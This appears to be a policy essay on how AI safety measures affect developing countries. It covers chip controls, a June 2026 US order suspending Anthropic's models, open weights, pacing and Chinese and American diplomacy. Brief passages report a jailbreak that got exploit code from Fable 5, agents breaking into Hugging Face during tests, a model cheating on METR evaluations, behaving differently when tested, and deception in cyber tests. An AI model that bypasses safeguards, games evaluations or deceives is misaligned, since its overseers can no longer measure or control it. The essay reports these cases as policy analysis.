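Lacina Koné heads Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and organisations. According to eTrade for all, he told the Global Dialogue that people want better jobs, health, education and public services, not better AI. A test based on those wishes would measure whether traders got loans or patients recovered.

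Independent evaluation is the usual reply, and it would help with conflicts of interest, but it would not by itself change which harms evaluators test for. An independent institute in London may still test for the harms that worry people in London. The UN panel found that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, and that hardly anyone has checked whether they work. The World Bank considers voluntary standards a powerful start but doubts that market forces will be enough, and it warns about rules that a government cannot enforce.

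One advantage buyers have over regulators is that they can set terms before they pay. A health ministry could require a supplier to provide test results for the country's main languages and to let the ministry publish any failures. A small state that asked for this alone might lose the supplier, but several states buying together would be harder to refuse.

### Safety work that builds local capacity

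Whether safety work helps development depends heavily on who does it and what remains when it ends. When local nurses, linguists and programmers build the test for a system, the ministry gets not only the certificate a foreign contractor would leave but also people who can examine the next system, choose between vendors or build a tool themselves. In remarks published by the United Nations, Gill has said that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. Building tests locally produces all three.

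Test questions in local languages, for example, can reveal unsafe answers, help developers improve a model and let a school system compare products. Testing for common failures also takes fairly little work. By a standard statistical rule, if native speakers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A small team could do this in a week or two, but would need to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model.

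Outside funding for AI in local languages is growing. In September 2026, 60 signatories, including frontier companies, governments, researchers and philanthropies, set a goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). Whether this builds local capacity will depend on who keeps the data and the jobs. The foundation has said that communities should share in the value through local ownership, and the project could also be judged on that in 2031.

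Incident response teams and monitoring in clinics belong in the same group. They need staff on site, and they help against ordinary fraud and faulty software as well as harm from AI. Rethink Priorities similarly advises funders to pay for local infrastructure and trained workers along with any AI tool.

Other safety work builds few skills in poorer countries. Evaluating a frontier model in San Francisco trains evaluators there, and a company's transparency report or a form that a start-up has to complete may add no skills anywhere. Frontier testing is still needed, because local checks cannot replace it. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 answers, a team would need to check about 300,000 answers and find no failures. A capable AI agent might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. For the rarest and worst failures, Malawi's health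 ministry, for example, will have to rely on tests that others run, and its officials will need enough training to ask what those tests left out.

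## Safety measures that restrict access to AI

Some safety measures conflict directly with using AI for development because they work by keeping technology from someone. They can leave a health ministry without a model, or without the chips to run one, whereas a ministry that has to rely on other people's tests can still use the model they tested. These measures may still prevent more harm than they cause, but the people they protect are often not the people who are denied access.

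The table lists five such measures. One concerns weights, the numbers that a company gets from training a model and that anyone needs to run it.

| Measure | Main danger | Who goes without | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | A rival state builds or runs dangerous systems | Buyers in restricted countries, whatever they want the chips for | No fixed end |
| Limited release | Criminals or spies use a model for attacks | Anyone the company does not select | Until the company trusts its safeguards |
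| Limits by nationality | Foreign attackers get a powerful model | Foreigners, and in June 2026 everyone | 18 days in June 2026 |
| Withheld weights | Users strip out the safeguards | People who want to run, adapt or inspect a model themselves | Usually for good |
| Pacing | Developers lose control of stronger systems | Everyone who would have used the stronger systems | Until safeguards catch up |

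### Chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to hold back China's military use of AI. The US government has changed the list of permitted chips several times since.

President Biden's administration announced a much wider rule in January 2025. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while most other countries, including nearly all of the Global South, would have faced a national limit. President Trump's administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

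The withdrawn rule would have exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips from a country's limit. That is enough for a university's research or a national translation service, but far too few to train a frontier model. A restriction that applies only at the scale of frontier training therefore does little harm to a poor country today. It does more harm if the country hopes to host a large commercial data centre, because investors may prefer a country where they do not need permission.

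A supplier can also rent out computing time in its own data centre and cut off a customer who misuses it. The customer can use the chips without owning them, but the supplier's government can end the service too.

### Limited release

A company can also choose who uses a finished model. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic first released Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, to a select group (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, so the company wanted to give defenders time to repair their systems.

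On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5, which was released to everyone, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin larger than in any earlier release.

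Releasing two versions restricts people less than withholding a model, since a teacher or an accountant loses almost nothing. But it harms people whose honest work looks like an attack. For example, a security team checking its hospital's software for flaws asks much the same questions as an intruder, and it gets the version that refuses them unless it is in the partner programme. Most of the poorest countries have no working national response team, so they would struggle even to nominate a partner. Anthropic could reduce this harm without opening Mythos to everyone by admitting a few regional teams that serve many countries.

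### The order of June 2026

Fable 5 was available for three days. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass its safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions.

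Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers from both models, including Americans, but kept its older models available. By the company's count, it had released the recalled product to hundreds of millions of people.

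Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

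The government feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards, but its letter gave no details. One official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that national security agencies could strengthen their defences first. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

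Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion and had shown Moussouris the report. But the directive contained no technical argument to weigh against theirs.

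Politics may have played a part in the decision, so it is hard to tell how far national security alone explains it. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post around the time of the order, according to The National.

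Americans got access back first. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls for everyone in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The government lifted the controls after working with Anthropic on a milder measure, a new classifier that Anthropic trained and that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If, for illustration, it wrongly blocked one request in 50, users would lose 2% of the service, and their loss would take about two and a half years to equal 18 days without service. In practice they lose less, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests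 to an older model.

Eighteen days is also only 5% of a year, well below the loss of roughly 25% at which safety measures stopped being worthwhile in the earlier two-country example. But nobody knew on 12 June how long the order would last. A hospital that may lose its triage system in one evening has to keep a backup ready and pay for it even in years when access is never interrupted.

Anthropic has since proposed that companies score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the method allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first. A common scale would give officials a better basis for choosing between a filter and a shutdown. None of the four criteria measures what users lose in a shutdown, so a government would have to weigh that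 separately.

### Trusted partners

The order made no exception for allies. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* that the EU's cyber security agency and NATO lost the access to Mythos they had gained earlier that month. British users also lost access to Fable, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before its launch.

Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France the following week. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told them that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States because their financial systems are interconnected. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that the technology's potential should be available to all countries. Some Europeans sympathized with the US government. Uljan Sharka, who runs the AI company Domyn,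 thought Anthropic had forced the government to act by advertising how well its models found vulnerabilities.

Diplomats at the summit discussed a narrower idea than Merz's principle. According to The National, "trusted partners", either countries or companies, would receive advanced models and use them to build defences against rivals such as China. This might have spared Germany in June. It would not help Kenya unless Kenya were included, although von der Leyen's argument applies there too, since Kenyan banks also connect to the world's payment systems.

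Giving access to any country that meets published conditions would be fairer than giving it to a list of friendly countries. A country could qualify by naming a responsible security team, keeping records of how it uses the model and agreeing to cut off anyone who misuses it. Poor countries would need help to meet even these conditions, but they would at least know what to work towards.

### Who hears about a danger first

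Some governments also learn of a danger before others do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

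The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. American officials had made a similar assessment three days earlier in a statement published by the National Security Agency.

Britain also learned of the discovery early. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the centre had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). At least one company, the internet firm Cloudflare, also received a briefing, according to its chief executive. The joint statement mentions no government other than the American one, though Washington may have warned other allies in secret.

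Everyone else had to guess. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on today's web were affected. One cryptography specialist worked out a likely target from the methods the NSA wanted operators to remove, and another passed on what a source had said. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects these clues and complains that the experts who know the truth are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the week's mixed messages left even specialists struggling to judge the threat.

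There is a good case for hiding the methods, since anyone who had them could start work on an attack. Hiding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. Attackers could use the names to decide where to look, but a central bank in Accra could also use them to decide which of its systems to replace first. The companies and the US government could have given the names in confidence to national response teams everywhere when they told their allies. Sharing the names more widely would have led to more leaks, and countries without a team would have needed a regional body to receive the warning for them.

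Whitehouse did not expect that criminals could use the discovery and said that it would remain "the domain of national security". This is less reassuring to a small state that mainly worries about a foreign intelligence service. The two governments known to have had early warning both run large intelligence services. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and used them, but offers no evidence. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to keep such flaws secret.

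Governments that had no early warning can still act, because the remedy is public. The NSA has published guidance on which cryptographic methods to find and remove, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Germany's cyber security agency recommended a rapid switch to quantum-safe cryptography on 3 December (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). People who use large online services and devices with automatic updates will get the new encryption without doing anything. Whitehouse said the new encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

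Identity cards, payment terminals and older government networks are harder to switch, because someone has to find and replace the old encryption in each one. A ministry could start with records that must stay secret for many years, since a spy can copy them now and decrypt them later. It could also ask each supplier for a dated plan. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, while Britain's timetable still calls for organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Soghoian warns that a hurried change costs more than a planned one and can bring important systems down.

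### Withheld weights and open models

Most frontier AI companies keep their models' weights secret, so customers have to send requests to the companies' computers. The companies can then watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw a model.

An open model, whose weights anyone may download, avoids several of the problems that the June order exposed. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy already running in a hospital in Dakar. Patients' records can stay in the building, and developers can adapt the model to Wolof without asking permission. Testing is also easier, because the version a local team checks today is the one nurses will use next year.

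But once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall it, even if it turns out to give real help with biological weapons. Anthropic could apply its new classifier to every Fable 5 user within weeks of Amazon's report, whereas people who run an open model decide for themselves whether to use a filter. A skilled user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

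Keeping a model's weights secret offers less protection when attackers can already get similar abilities elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open models, was among the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, so keeping Fable's weights secret does not prevent attackers from using AI to find those flaws. For stronger abilities, secrecy delays attackers. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models match the cyber abilities of closed ones after four to seven months.

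Those months help only people who can use them to repair their systems. A large bank with access to Mythos can find and fix many of its flaws before an open model of similar strength appears. A ministry with no security team may fix nothing, and would then be just as vulnerable when the open model arrives. Poor countries therefore wait longer for a model they could run themselves, but get little protection from the delay unless someone also helps them fix their systems.

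The case for keeping model weights secret is stronger in biology. Vaccines and systems for detecting outbreaks can take years to build, so delaying a release by a few months accomplishes little. If tests show that a model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, its developer has good reason never to release the weights.

Companies could still release a lot, including small models for narrow medical tasks. A company could also publish the weights of an older general model after checking what a determined user could do with the safeguards removed. It could let foreign evaluators examine newer weights inside a secure facility. China already offers open models to developing countries, so these countries often choose between a Chinese open model and an American closed one. Both require someone to pay for chips, electricity and engineers.

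### Pacing and gatekeeping

Under pacing, people keep today's models and wait longer for better ones. Supporters of pacing mainly worry about systems that escape their developers' control, and limits on customers do not address that danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests, before the question of who could buy them arose.

Thorough testing would be a milder measure if it worked well enough, but some of the evidence is discouraging. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out that one of the models in the break-in had earlier cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure its capabilities. If evaluators cannot tell what a model can do, waiting may be the only safe choice, at least until better tests exist.

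Mohammad Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix report that he took the calls for pacing seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies. President Milei of Argentina also objected to giving a few people power over what others may create, but he concluded that governments should not regulate in advance at all. Dar's position allows for regulation but raises the question of who would control it.

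The warning applies most strongly if governments slow only the release of new models. Companies could then keep building stronger models and using them internally, and their home governments would probably see the results first. Something like this had happened by December, when unreleased models had found the weaknesses in cryptography and the US government knew about them before the public did. Under such a slowdown, the rest of the world would have only older models to defend itself against whatever the newer ones discovered.

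Slowing development is less one-sided, because the leading companies' advantage stops growing while others catch up. It can still become gatekeeping. If a rule caps the computing power anyone may use for training, a newcomer can match the leaders but can't pass them. If the rule allows exceptions, whoever grants them decides who may go further.

Pakistan's concern suggests some conditions for a pacing agreement. The agreement would limit what companies build and use internally as well as what they sell. It would state which test results or date would end the slowdown, and keep existing models on sale in every country that can buy them now. Countries without frontier companies would have votes in the body that makes these decisions. Waiting would still harm these countries, but they would have a say in how long the slowdown lasts.

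### A partnership of middle powers

Countries that don't want to depend on the US government's decisions could try to build frontier models themselves. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University and Rafael Andersson Lipcsey of Accelerate Europe propose that they do it together. They argue that a country like Sweden must now either adopt foreign systems and accept that another government may withdraw them, or limit its use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily.

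Under one proposal, a few mid-sized economies would pool computing power, energy, researchers and data. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent, while another member could bring more chips or specialised data. Members would share costs and decisions, and each would have guaranteed access to the resulting models. Others could join once the arrangement worked.

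Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also want members to influence how developers train and control these models. Access to Mythos 5 would not have given Europe that influence, and the model behaved alarmingly during cyber tests in July. The AI Security Institute said this was the first time it had clearly seen risks from autonomy and deception appear in the real world without specific prompting. A partnership could reward honesty in training and avoid rushing, although Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that it would not automatically favour safety.

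The main practical obstacle is a lack of computing power. Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI computing power as the United States, and the gap is expected to remain large through 2030. Members could combine their computing power through distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model, but nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques for this work at the scale of the largest frontier models. The partnership also would not make chips and would probably still buy American designs, so the US government could restrict the chips instead of the models.

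A sceptic could also object that a new frontier developer would add another competitor to a race. The partners would want models good enough to justify their cost, and falling behind would tempt them to cut back on safety. If they chose caution instead, their own hospitals and companies might not want to use the expensive models that resulted. The partners would also need computing power, and universities and businesses already use much of what Europe has.

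A government can protect itself more cheaply against another order like the one in June by keeping contracts with suppliers in two countries, making sure its systems can switch between them, and running an adapted open model for services that must never stop. These precautions would have prevented much of the disruption to ordinary services, but they would not have replaced Mythos 5 for NATO, and they would give Sweden no say in how anyone trains the next model.

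The proposal offers less to the poorest countries. Kenya and Bangladesh could contribute engineers and language data, but Malawi has little of what the founders would need. As a non-member, Malawi would depend on the partnership's goodwill, much as Sweden now depends on the US government's. The founders could avoid this by reserving part of their computing power for non-members to buy at cost, which would be easier to agree on before they had anything to sell.

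## Whether development language helps powerful states avoid constraints

A government can use the word "safety" to keep AI from other countries, and it can use the word "development" to stop them from checking its own AI. The avoidance argument is about the second danger and has four steps.

1. A state with frontier AI companies presents AI to the world as a matter of growth, national sovereignty or solidarity with the poor.
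2. Officials in poorer countries come to see oversight as an obstacle to their own growth.
3. Negotiators who need those countries' support leave out obligations and settle for a voluntary text.
4. The powerful state signs the text and carries on as before.

A remark at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 illustrates the second step. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize AI's opportunities, according to Chen's *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (2026). This is sensible advice for a Mongolian start-up but poor advice for a company that trains frontier models, and a testing rule could easily apply only to the latter. The second step works only if people assume that regulation would apply to the start-up.

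If the argument is right, powerful states will support texts about access and reject texts about verification, and they will justify the rejection by what poorer countries would lose rather than by their own interests. Countries that accept their offers will lose interest in overseeing frontier AI, and texts that focus more on development will impose fewer obligations. The record since 2024 matches some of these predictions and contradicts the rest.

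### The United States

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, according to Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, in passages reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025).

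Vance spoke of growth, but he was mainly defending the growth of an American industry, and he presented other countries as its partners and customers. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. More than 60 governments, including China's, signed it, as Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reports.

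The Paris statement was about inclusion and bound nobody, so a state that wanted to use development as cover would have signed it. In Paris, a powerful state therefore rejected international rules openly, without the disguise that the avoidance argument describes. Not every refusal to sign had the same motive. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that a British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance, so Britain's stated objection was that the text did too little.

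The New Delhi summit a year later fits the argument better. The United States endorsed its declaration, which was also voluntary. That same week, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI. He instead offered other countries "sovereign AI capability", meaning that they would build their own services on American technology. He argued that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, and that a country should not put off joining the AI economy until it had tried and failed to become self-sufficient (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

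Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said more bluntly, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack" (quoted in Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI*, 2026). The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips to models. The appeals to growth and sovereignty and the rejection of oversight were thus all part of an effort to sell American AI.

Four months later, the American order against Anthropic's newest models showed that a country that accepted this offer would not control whether the service ran. Arthur Mensch had described this danger in New Delhi, where he told delegates that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch had a commercial interest in saying so, because he runs the French AI company Mistral, which sells an alternative, but he was right about the risk.

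Elsewhere, the US government has rarely used development language and has openly cited self-interest instead. The trade publication Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that, by the time the G7 met in Évian in June 2026, the government had made clear that it opposed multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage. At the same summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, so the government was resisting something that the head of a leading American company had requested.

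The United States also did not join the Finnish–Norwegian call. On 29 September, eight days after the call appeared, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

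The Trump administration is therefore willing to pressure AI companies, and its June order was far harsher than anything in the call. But it has been unwilling to share that power with other governments. It did not need to invoke the poor to secure the accord, because no other government had to agree to it.

### China's resolution and action plan

China has used development language longer and more consistently. Basu, who studies disputes over sovereignty in cyberspace, notes that the UN resolution China sponsored in July 2024 linked AI to both sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes cooperation on capacity building.

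Sovereignty protects weak member states from interference, but it also protects powerful ones, which have more to inspect, from verification. Zambia can cite it when a foreign company or government tries to dictate which systems it uses, and China can cite it when someone proposes to inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou.

Still, nobody can point to an obligation that the July resolution displaced. The American resolution four months earlier was just as voluntary, and no proposal for verification was before the General Assembly that summer.

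A year later, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 points, among them safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. It opens with the "unprecedented" opportunities and risks of AI and the need to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, as reproduced by dig.watch).

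In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI must always remain under human control, and he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same part of the speech, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He was clearly objecting to American limits on chip exports.

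On export controls, China's interests only partly overlap with those of poorer countries. An exemption for small orders would satisfy a university in Senegal but not a Chinese frontier developer. When China objects to the controls on behalf of the Global South, it asks for much more than most of the Global South can use.

The chair's statement from the same conference contains the most specific Chinese-sponsored language on frontier AI. It says that leading companies should develop AI with prudence, fit their models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely, and that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). Four of its 15 points are mainly about safety or misuse, which a government using development language only to avoid discussing safety would not have needed to include. But all four are advice, and the statement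 names nobody to check whether companies follow it.

China also regulates AI heavily at home, partly to control what citizens can read, so its government is unlikely to fear regulation itself. It could hope to avoid having foreigners make the rules or check compliance, which the United States has also resisted.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the same speech, Xi celebrated the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. He said it was China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organization is the best test of the avoidance argument because it has a treaty and a list of members to examine, which are rarely available.

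Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By August there were 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe, as listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa. India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Mongolia were not on the list. In early November, when there were 38 members, China became the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported.

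Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has examined the agreement article by article. The organization needs only three ratifications to begin work. It has a Secretariat and a Council, in which every member has a seat. The Council decides by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend, so China has no veto. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 members, but the minimum attendance is 20, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. With 38 members, a decision would take 18 votes at minimum attendance, or fewer if some members abstained.

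Members will pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The Council may also accept money from companies, as long as this does not distort the organization's aims. A member can leave with a year's notice.

One of the organization's four purposes is to address AI's risks collectively, but its functions are mostly about supply: matching members that need AI with members that offer it, building capacity, aligning rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. The table compares these functions and the Shanghai chair's statement with the requests to governments in the Finnish–Norwegian call.

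| Request in the call | Functions of the new organization | Shanghai chair's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | None | Companies should add "necessary guardrails" |
| Access for outside evaluators | None | None |
| Coordinated standards | Members align rules and technical standards | Countries should recognise one another's standards |
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | None | Calls for risk warnings and emergency response |
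| An institution that could make verification possible | A new institution, without this task | Supports the UN's dialogue and scientific panel |
| No wider gap in access | A central aim | A central aim |

A Chinese company that released a dangerous model would not break any of the organization's current rules. This could change, because the Council can set up subsidiary bodies, and Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. For now, China has gained a headquarters, a network of partners and a reputation for generosity without giving up any identifiable freedom of action.

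The organization may also serve interests that have little to do with avoiding constraints. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of China's approach lowers barriers for Chinese AI exporters and raises costs for American firms. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the think tank CEIAS asked three experts to say whose interests the organization serves. The economist Alicia García Herrero described a plan to make Chinese open models the world's default, but doubted that the companies would earn much from models that anyone can download. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS expected the organization to give China steady supporters at the UN and new openings for its technology, mostly by bringing together what China already does with individual countries.

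A government with these commercial and diplomatic aims would have founded the organization even if nobody had proposed inspecting frontier models, so it is hard to infer from the founding that the government wanted to avoid inspection.

Blablová also thought the organization could make AI safer in many countries by encouraging better testing of Chinese models, since studies have found some leading ones easier to jailbreak than comparable Western models. The organization's record of testing Chinese models will be more informative than its founding documents.

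The membership list is a problem for the avoidance argument because, in the cases that can be checked, joining the organization did not turn poorer countries against oversight. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan all accepted the offer of development and signed the agreement in July. Two months later, their presidents signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, which asked for mandatory testing of frontier models. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan had gone to Shanghai and praised China's leadership. These three countries are only some of the founders, and others, such as Russia and Belarus, may have joined partly because the organization would never ask to inspect anything.

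### India as host

India had different reasons for putting development first when it hosted the New Delhi summit. It has few frontier developers to shield from international rules, but many engineers, customers and sites for data centres. Nolan reports that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said after the summit that India expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology within two years.

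Some of that figure should be treated with caution. Two Indian conglomerates made the largest pledges: $110 billion over seven years from Reliance and $100 billion by 2035 from Adani. If they spend evenly, they will spend only about $50 billion between them in the first two years. Microsoft's $50 billion by 2030 covers the whole Global South, not just India. Even so, the summit succeeded as an investment fair. OpenAI became the first customer of an Indian company's new data centre business, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru.

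India, which hosted the first summit in the Global South, also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI. It thus sided with the United States in the AI contest with China, and did so for industrial reasons.

The companies at the summit voluntarily committed to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers had neglected. Better testing is useful safety work for a country with hundreds of languages, but neither commitment would delay a release or let an outsider examine a model for dangerous abilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, said that participants had talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that the official outcome left these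 risks out.

France had been in a similar position a year earlier. CSIS judges that the Paris summit's wide scope made consensus harder but helped France attract interest in its AI sector. The French government announced more than €109 billion in investment. A host that wants money from AI companies has a reason to avoid subjects that might discourage their executives or the American delegation from attending.

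This suggests that the avoidance argument should allow for one state to move a summit towards growth while others escape constraints. India wanted data centres, and American and Chinese companies left the summit without new limits on their models. That outcome followed from India's aim without anyone having to plan it. It will probably recur as long as governments competing for investment take turns setting the agenda.

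### Military AI

Most of these discussions have excluded military AI. The UN resolutions of March and July 2024 cover only non-military AI, and the founding agreement of the Shanghai organization restricts it to civilian AI. Global Issues reported that the organisers of the Bridgetown summit also kept military uses off the agenda, although the meeting was about safety.

There are legitimate reasons for this. The General Assembly adopts separate resolutions on military AI (Magliveras lists three from its two most recent sessions), and the Security Council discussed AI and international security in September 2026. A resolution on clinics and schools would probably not have passed without a vote if it had also limited software that selects targets. Poorer countries got a text on capacity building sooner because states did not have to settle the laws of war first.

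But the states with the most advanced armed forces and intelligence services gain the most freedom. They can endorse human control of AI in Shanghai or New York without saying anything about their own drones or cyber units. A small state that buys drones abroad also gains some freedom, though much less. Civilians in wars such as Sudan's gain nothing, and AI may already be more dangerous for them than for anyone else.

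Civilian and military uses are also difficult to separate for frontier AI, because the models are general-purpose. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's power grid. If governments one day created an institution that could verify what frontier developers do, but only in the civilian domain, a government could keep inspectors out of a data centre by declaring it military. Each government would decide how much to exempt, and only those with a great deal of computing power could make much use of the exemption.

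Development language makes the exclusion of weapons look natural, since a text built around the Sustainable Development Goals has no obvious place for them. But it can't be the main cause, because a summit devoted to AI safety also excluded them, and governments were keeping their arsenals out of unrelated agreements long before anyone talked about an AI divide.

### What poorer countries want for themselves

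On 24 September 2026, Vice President Kashim Shettima of Nigeria delivered his president's statement to the General Assembly. Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." They also quote his next remarks, in which he acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but said it could also transform health care, education, agriculture, government and productivity.

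Nigeria's government has its own reasons to want the technology and to resent being told to fear it, without any prompting from American or Chinese diplomats. The country is short of doctors and teachers, has no frontier company to protect, and had not joined the Shanghai organization by August. People who think such statements merely repeat Washington's or Beijing's views assume that African governments can't work out their own interests.

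Some people outside government also want to discuss more than catastrophe. Three scholars at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who likewise had no industry to defend, welcomed the Paris summit's move away from a narrow focus on safety, although they thought the summit had missed a chance for global governance (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*).

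Powerful states can still use development language to avoid constraints when poorer countries mean what they say. A powerful state can use another country's claim only if somebody believes it, and Nigeria's refusal is more useful to an American negotiator because Nigeria means it. Exposing a deception would be enough if poorer countries had merely been deceived, but they have real needs, so supporters of oversight have to show that a testing rule would apply to a handful of frontier developers and leave a Nigerian hospital free to buy what it needs. Norway and Finland tried to show this in their call and won over Kenya, though apparently not Nigeria.

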